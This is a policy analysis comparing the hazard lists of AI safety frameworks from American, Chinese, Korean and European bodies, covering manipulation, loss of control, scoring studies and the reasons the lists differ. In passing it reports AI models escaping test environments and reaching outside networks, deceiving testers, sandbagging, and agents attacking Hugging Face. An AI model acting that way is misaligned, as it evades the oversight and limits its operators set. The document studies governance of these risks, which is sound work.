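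The Shanghai laboratory's persuasion test also relies on dialogue, but the model would probably still reach the yellow zone, as most models did in 2025. Evaluators would then recommend controlled deployment.

OpenAI would not restrict the model under its Preparedness Framework, which excludes persuasion. OpenAI's ban on political campaigning would let it shut down the campaign's account, but only after someone had started using the model. Under its governance framework, OpenAI would recognise the campaign as harmful manipulation, but the framework has no tier for this hazard, so OpenAI would again have to rely on monitoring after release. Monitoring would not work if the campaign ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

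Microsoft and xAI both list harmful manipulation, but neither has published a level at which it would act. NVIDIA could give a high risk score to a model that writes persuasive messages, much as it did in its own example about disinformation. Meta and Amazon have no category for such a model, although Meta's framework would be relevant if the messages were scams. Persuasive writing would not cross either of G42's thresholds.

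Election manipulation fits NAVER's new grid poorly. Voters are members of society, but a manipulated election doesn't necessarily harm any of the three values that NAVER protects. NAVER might still call the service a notable risk because of its broad scope, and choose safety measures before launch. LG would test the model's answers for disinformation and political bias.

Consequences are most certain in China. TC260's framework names cognitive warfare without setting a threshold, but the binding content rules would require a security assessment if the provider offered the model to the public. Officials would care much more about what the messages said than about how well they worked. They would reject even a dull call to overthrow the socialist system, but might accept a highly manipulative message in favour of official policy.

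California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover the campaign. An EU signatory would have to assess it as harmful manipulation.

### What the 63% and 43% measure

In a December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, from 0% if the company doesn't mention the subject to 100% for exemplary treatment. One researcher gave the initial scores for risk identification, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

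OpenAI scored 63% and Google DeepMind 43% for their treatment of known risks. Each figure is the average of two equally weighted marks:

| Company | Coverage of known risks | Reasons for exclusions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 42.5% |

Stelling and colleagues found that Google was the only company to cover all four of their suggested domains: cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation and automated AI research. OpenAI's higher score doesn't mean that it tracks more hazards, because it made up for its missing domain partly by dividing autonomy into narrower risks such as sandbagging and replication.

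Google's 10% score for exclusions is hard to reconcile with the scoring rules. A company can score well by justifying its exclusions, or by covering all four domains and breaking loss of control into more specific risks. Google seems to have taken the second route. If it had scored 75% for exclusions, its average would have been 75%, higher than OpenAI's. The scorers may have wanted Google to explain why it left out narrower risks such as replication.

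The gap also has little effect on the overall ranking. Known risks count for 40% of the risk identification score, which is a quarter of the total, so a 20-point difference here changes the total by only two points.

Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four domains. They group research automation with loss of control, so their count is lower than a count of the table's columns. Google, for example, has thresholds in five columns but covers four domains by their count.

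The study has several limitations, most of which it acknowledges. It checks whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model could still earn full marks. It also takes each framework at face value. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear. The scale is also coarse enough that two reasonable scorers could easily differ by 25 points on a single criterion.

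The overall score is a particularly poor guide to how many hazards a framework covers. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Google's 20%, although G42 had thresholds for only two hazards. G42 got 38% for governance, compared with Google's 12%. Readers who distrust this result because SaferAI helped G42 can check each mark against the published explanations.

Stelling and colleagues also assessed whether companies search for hazards that nobody has listed yet, which a comparison of lists can't show. No company scored above 10% on this. A danger outside the seven columns could therefore go unnoticed by everyone in the table.

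### Surveys that newer versions have overtaken

METR listed the threats in the same twelve frameworks in its December 2025 survey. Counting its entries gives a useful earlier snapshot:

| Hazard | Frameworks covering it, out of 12 | Exceptions or examples |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | All but Cohere |
| Cyber offence | 11 | All but NAVER |
| AI research automation | 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, Amazon |
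| Loss of control or misalignment | 3 | Google DeepMind, NAVER, xAI |
| Harmful manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | Magic |

The hazards Cohere left out include nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication, which it had considered. It said it rejected them because studies of their likelihood were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" (quoted by Stelling and colleagues).

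METR also recorded what companies promised to do about the threats. Nine companies set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon was among those that set them for deployment but not for development, so companies that covered a hazard did not always promise to stop developing a model because of it.

Bengio and colleagues published a similar table of twelve companies' frameworks in February 2026 and concluded that the frameworks cover similar risks with slight variations. That is true of these companies, but the sample includes no Chinese document and only two companies outside North America. They describe TC260's framework separately, as voluntary guidance, and note that company frameworks give less emphasis to some prominent risks, including unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent. The 2026 edition of their own report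 likewise dropped bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

In their surveys of version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, METR and Bengio et al. both list CBRN weapons, autonomous AI research and cyber operations among the threats, but Bengio et al. add that the cyber category was "under assessment". METR quotes one CBRN threshold for a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training, and a higher one for a model that substantially helps moderately resourced state programmes.

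Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. The rewrite was substantial, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic made three more updates by the end of May, and the newest known version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The surveys are therefore an unreliable guide to what Anthropic now promises.

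Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and NAVER have also issued new versions, so half of the twelve entries are out of date. Most of the changes concern two hazards. Five of the companies in METR's survey now list harmful manipulation (Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, xAI and, in its governance framework, OpenAI), up from two. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have added loss of control, while NAVER has dropped it. The surveys are still a fair guide to the American companies on biological weapons and cyber offence. These companies' newer versions changed the details of some thresholds but removed neither hazard.

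## Why some hazards recur across countries and others do not

Biological weapons and cyber offence have stayed on most lists through two years of revisions, while manipulation and loss of control have been added and removed. The reasons given in the frameworks leave much of this pattern unexplained.

| Decision | Reason the author gave | What outsiders have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | It didn't fit the criteria, and many of the risks need a society-wide response | Which criterion it failed |
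| Google adds harmful manipulation, September 2025 | Early research suggested severe risks | Whether the EU's code also influenced the decision |
| xAI adds harmful manipulation, June 2026 | An analysis that followed the EU's code | Little |
| G42 sets only two thresholds, February 2025 | An internal risk analysis with outside advice | Why autonomy and manipulation had to wait |
| NAVER replaces its list, July 2026 | AI is moving into services, and a new law took effect | Why weapons and loss of control disappeared |
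| The Shanghai AI Laboratory leaves out illegal speech, July 2025 | None known | Whether existing law made an entry unnecessary |
| TC260 describes disobedient models in detail, September 2026 | Reported incidents and the speed of progress | Whether diplomacy also played a part |

There are six possible explanations for some of these gaps, and several may apply to the same hazard. Pairs of documents that share a country or an author provide the most useful evidence because they differ in fewer ways.

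### Shared science

An evaluator in Shanghai can use the same biology questions as one in San Francisco, and an exploit works or fails the same way in both places. If shared science explains why some hazards recur across countries, frameworks everywhere should list the hazards that have established tests, and should add other hazards late or describe them only vaguely.

Cyber offence is the best example. American companies and the Shanghai laboratory all test models on hacking tasks. Four leading Chinese companies have delayed or weakened a model because of its hacking ability, although none had a published framework. Tests for loss of control are less mature. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists assessing this risk as a problem for researchers to work on.

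Biological weapons fit less well. The Shanghai laboratory has used the existing tests, but no leading Chinese company is known to have changed a model because of the information it could provide about pathogens. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation from May 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that people in China have long been more sceptical than Americans about CBRN risks from AI. His explanation, which he calls "half-baked", is that Americans expect foreign terrorists to attack them, whereas the Chinese government worries mainly about domestic terrorists and the United States.

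Julian Gewirtz, who used to direct China policy at the US National Security Council, disagrees. He says the Communist Party plans for catastrophe more than any other regime he can think of. In his view, its relative lack of concern comes from assumptions about how AI differs from existing capabilities, and those assumptions may be changing.

Better evidence of uplift could bring the Chinese and American lists closer together if Gewirtz is right, but it would have less effect in Beijing if Sheehan is. Gewirtz suggests looking at Japan, which has suffered a sarin attack, though neither he nor Sheehan had the data to do so. If the Japanese are no more worried than others about AI and chemical weapons, experience of terrorism probably isn't the main factor.

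Chinese scepticism isn't universal either. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, names cyber risks and biological misuse as logical starting points for cooperation with the United States.

### Shared advisers and summit promises

Lists may also resemble each other because of shared advisers. The clearest case is G42, which took advice from METR and SaferAI and set thresholds for two hazards that American companies already tracked.

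METR has made this kind of borrowing easy by putting its safety framework template in the public domain. The template is available in English, French and simplified Chinese, and already includes the EU code's four risks. A Chinese developer could adopt all four without consulting anyone in Europe or the US, though none of the eight leading Chinese companies appears to have done so.

Summit promises explain less, since the Seoul commitments list no hazards. Z.ai signed them but has published no framework, and NAVER removed weapons from its list after signing. DeepSeek did not sign, but it reportedly tests its models for frontier risks and keeps the results private (*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter from the American think tank SCSP, 2026).

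Regular contact between experts hasn't produced a common set of priorities either. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* includes a first-hand account of unofficial talks between the two countries, in which participants understood "AI safety" very differently. Chinese participants concentrated on existing problems such as chip restrictions, content compliance and copyright in training data, while Americans concentrated on catastrophic risks and agents that might escape control.

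### Existing law

A developer has little reason to repeat in a voluntary framework what the law already requires. This could explain why the Shanghai framework has no category for illegal speech, which Chinese law already requires providers of public chatbots to screen for. New rules will probably also change which hazards developers list, as the EU's code did at Microsoft and xAI.

Legal obligations can also leave a company less time for the other hazards. Sheehan observes that Chinese laboratories have many regulatory obligations and do little voluntary testing for frontier risks, while American laboratories have historically had few obligations and put much more effort into voluntary tests. SCSP likewise thinks that Chinese developers usually worry less about a future capability threshold than about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which could endanger their business.

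Lack of time is a good explanation for why few Chinese companies have frameworks, but it explains the choice of hazards less well, since the same companies did address hacking.

The idea that companies leave out hazards already covered by law does not fit the United States well. Most American companies leave misinformation out of their frameworks, even though the First Amendment protects most political speech from government punishment, including many false statements. LG drew on South Korea's constitution and laws when it wrote its list of sensitive subjects, so existing law gave it reasons to add content risks.

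### Who writes the document, and for what purpose

National politics does not seem to determine which hazards a framework lists, since two Chinese frameworks differ widely. The Shanghai framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities but has no category for illegal speech. TC260's framework covers speech, jobs and supply chains without setting thresholds for abilities. They differ even though the director of the Shanghai laboratory now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

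The frameworks' purposes explain much of the difference. TC260 says that regulators should act promptly against risks to people's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. A list that broad has to cover more than weapons. The drafting process probably also lengthened the list, because 26 research institutes, universities and companies took part, according to OhmyNews, and each could suggest additions.

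Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory told China Daily in 2025 that the higher aim of TC260's version 2.0 was to protect national security, social stability and the long-term continuity of humankind.

The pattern of states listing social harms and companies listing weapons has exceptions, and a document's purpose explains them better than its authorship. California's SB 53 is a state law, but it measures harm in deaths and dollars and leaves out manipulation because California wanted to prevent catastrophes. NVIDIA and LG are companies, yet both list discrimination. In LG's case, the aim was to judge everything a chatbot might say.

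Explaining a list of hazards by its purpose risks circular reasoning, because a reader can always invent a purpose that matches the list. The explanation is only convincing when the framework states its purpose separately, as California's does in its definition of catastrophic risk.

### Capability and business

A company that makes its money from search and shopping should worry less about AI research automation than one that uses its models to build new ones. NAVER seems to be a good test because its own framework shifted from catastrophes to everyday harms as the company built AI into more of its services.

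South Korea's AI Basic Act, which includes rules on high-impact uses, took effect between the two versions of NAVER's framework, so it might have changed the list even if NAVER's business had stayed the same. Both versions also omit research automation, the hazard this explanation most directly concerns, so the change is mainly evidence about weapons and loss of control.

Amazon and Z.ai are harder to explain. Amazon has a threshold for research automation, even though it earns most of its money from shopping and cloud services. Z.ai wants its models to improve themselves but has published no threshold for the dangers this poses.

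China's industrial policy may influence TC260's risk list more than it influences any company's. SCSP reports that the government's "AI+" initiative aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Those targets give the government good reason to worry about agents with excessive permissions, and TC260 devotes a separate clause to agents.

China's public emphasis on using AI across the economy also lets its diplomats argue that the United States is responsible for the most dangerous advances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). But American officials say they have found evidence that groups linked to China are trying to steal or copy the best American models. If so, China wants similar capabilities, and its emphasis on everyday uses is a poor guide to which hazards its developers will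 face.

### Political values and interests

The best evidence that politics affects China's list comes from Chen Yixin, the country's minister of state security. In September 2026 he described six kinds of AI risk, including threats to the security of the political regime, in a magazine affiliated with China's internet regulator (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

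None of the American frameworks aims to protect a ruling party, but SCSP reports that Chen began with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use synthetic video and audio, along with automated accounts, for "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake about a senior leader could cause unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership and tighter control of online information, but not slower AI development.

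*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) takes this argument furthest. Remler, who works at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, argues that China's AI governance "is not about safety in the Western sense" but is an instrument of political control. His evidence is strong for the binding content rules, which require models to reflect socialist values.

A political explanation is weaker for TC260's framework. Remler notes that version 2.0 listed "challenges to existing social order", which sounds like a reference to dissent. China Daily says the entry is about AI upending traditional industries and conventional views on employment, childbirth and education. Many democratic governments have similar worries. TC260's entry on models that deceive their testers would also be useful to an operator with no interest in Chinese politics.

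American politics may also influence which hazards companies list, though no company is known to have given it as a reason. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration called for NIST, the US standards institute, to remove references to misinformation from its AI risk management framework. A company that added misinformation to its own framework after that might have looked partisan. The timing doesn't fit the two best-known decisions, however, since OpenAI dropped persuasion three months before the plan appeared and Google added manipulation two months after it.

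OpenAI and Google made opposite choices even though both are American companies, so national values can't explain the difference. Their different criteria for including a hazard explain it better. American values could still have affected how Google defined manipulation. Its threshold depends on how far a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour, not on whether the model's messages are true. This is a natural choice for a company in a country where the government can't punish most political falsehoods, though Google has not given this as its reason.

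### Are ideological security and harmful manipulation the same hazard?

Chinese officials use "ideological security" to mean protecting the state's official values, while American and European documents refer to "harmful manipulation". If both terms describe the same hazard, the lists overlap more than they appear to.

| Question | Ideological security | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what should the rule protect? | The party-state and its official values | People whose beliefs or behaviour someone might distort, and anyone who could suffer as a result |
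| Against whom? | Hostile forces, domestic critics and models that express the wrong values | Anyone who uses a model to manipulate people, or the model itself |
| Who judges? | Regulators, mainly by the content of a message | Developers, mainly by its effect on people, with some outside oversight in the EU |

There is a good case for treating the two as one hazard, since both involve using machines to change what large numbers of people believe. Chen's fake video of a leader could do that, and a similar video of an American candidate just before an election would alarm people in Washington.

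Some Chinese speakers discuss manipulation of users and disruption of public opinion together. At a Beijing seminar in July 2026, Wang Wei, an executive at the social media company Weibo, said that AI affects users' judgement and could erode social trust and disrupt the order of public opinion, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident*. The effect on users' judgement would count as manipulation under Google's framework if it were severe enough. The order of public opinion is closer to what Chinese regulators protect.

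But manipulation and threats to ideological security can each occur without the other. If a chatbot writes a calm, accurate article about corruption among senior officials, it manipulates nobody, but a Chinese regulator could treat the article as a threat to ideological security. A chatbot that uses flattery and fear to make lonely users more loyal to the party is manipulating them without threatening the official ideology.

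A model may also threaten ideological security without anyone trying to influence people. Remler reports that Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western models could subtly affect users because their training data reflects Western political values. He has a similar worry about Chinese models, which he says carry party ideology into foreign software. Both countries therefore have some suspicion of a rival's values, but only China's rules turn it into a legal duty for chatbot providers.

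The American approach differs in who judges, but it isn't neutral. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. A private company therefore decides which changes in belief are harmful. Its decision applies to its own model, whereas a Chinese regulator can restrict what every public chatbot in the country tells its users.

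It is more accurate to treat them as two hazards with a useful overlap. Xiao suggests that the two governments could coordinate their responses to AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes. They could probably agree that a faked video of a leader is dangerous, as long as the agreement covered the deception and not the political opinion behind it.

### Why loss of control rose on China's agenda

The main reasons Chinese officials have given for paying more attention to loss of control are incidents and the speed of AI progress. In a text box in version 3.0, TC260 cites studies and tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broke through the limits of their test environments and connected to outside networks. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that AI was developing at "an incredible speed" and that governments should promptly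 strengthen safeguards to keep it under control, ETV Bharat reported.

Outside analysts also emphasise events in the United States. Sheehan asked people involved in TC260's 2025 framework what its language on safety meant. They told him the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. Anthropic then announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and Sheehan's contacts gave conflicting accounts of the reaction in Beijing. Some said officials treated Mythos as just another cybersecurity problem, while others said officials seemed shaken.

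OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that China was watching such incidents "very closely" and was growing more concerned about loss of control. An unnamed American official told the newspaper that Chen's essay accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. The official's claim would be important evidence if true, but outsiders can't check it.

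Chinese officials were discussing the risk years before the recent incidents, so incidents can't be the whole explanation. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who warned the Security Council in 2023 that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Recent incidents explain the new detail in TC260's framework better than they explain China's original interest.

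Chinese AI experts have probably helped too. Sheehan says people inside the Chinese system have worked to bring these risks to the leadership's attention. Xiao points out that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need to evaluate its safety. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse of Concordia AI says Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

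Loss of control may have risen on China's agenda without getting close to the top. SCSP argues that the officials and scientists who work on frontier risks have much less authority than the country's security and industrial agencies. It also notes that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official who promises safe AI may mean that the model obeys its operator, that the public is protected from accidents, or that the regime is secure.

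### Sincere concern or diplomatic signal

MIRI, an American non-profit that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, takes the Chinese statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate. It has collected many of them, but most of the official ones come from speeches or documents for international audiences. A government that only wanted to appear responsible could have said the same things.

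Remler told the Los Angeles Times that the party would obviously dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule, but that it was "a huge leap" to assume Beijing would therefore want a negotiated solution, especially when it believes it is behind. Chan, by contrast, sees China becoming more willing to discuss an agreement as it appears to fall behind. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thinks a lack of guardrails probably suits both Xi and Trump.

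Chinese commentators acknowledge the diplomatic purpose of TC260's framework. One expert, Hong, told China Daily that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms and that its measures showed a willingness to cooperate. The concern can still be sincere, since the same document can both reassure foreigners and guide Chinese engineers.

Some Chinese observers have similar doubts about American motives. Geopolitechs describes a belief that the United States asks to negotiate when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. CNA reports that after several American AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, a China Daily editorial described their proposals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

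Domestic measures, such as the May 2026 policy on AI agents and the planned mandatory standard for their safety, are better evidence of sincerity than speeches because they impose costs on Chinese companies. Chen also published his warning in a domestic magazine, although he must have known foreigners would read it. These actions suggest real concern about agents that disobey their operators.

They don't show that China would accept outside limits on its most advanced models. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint testing could be used to spy on Chinese companies. It also reports that inspecting a model's internal workings would probably be unacceptable. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but according to SCSP, neither agreed to slow anything down.
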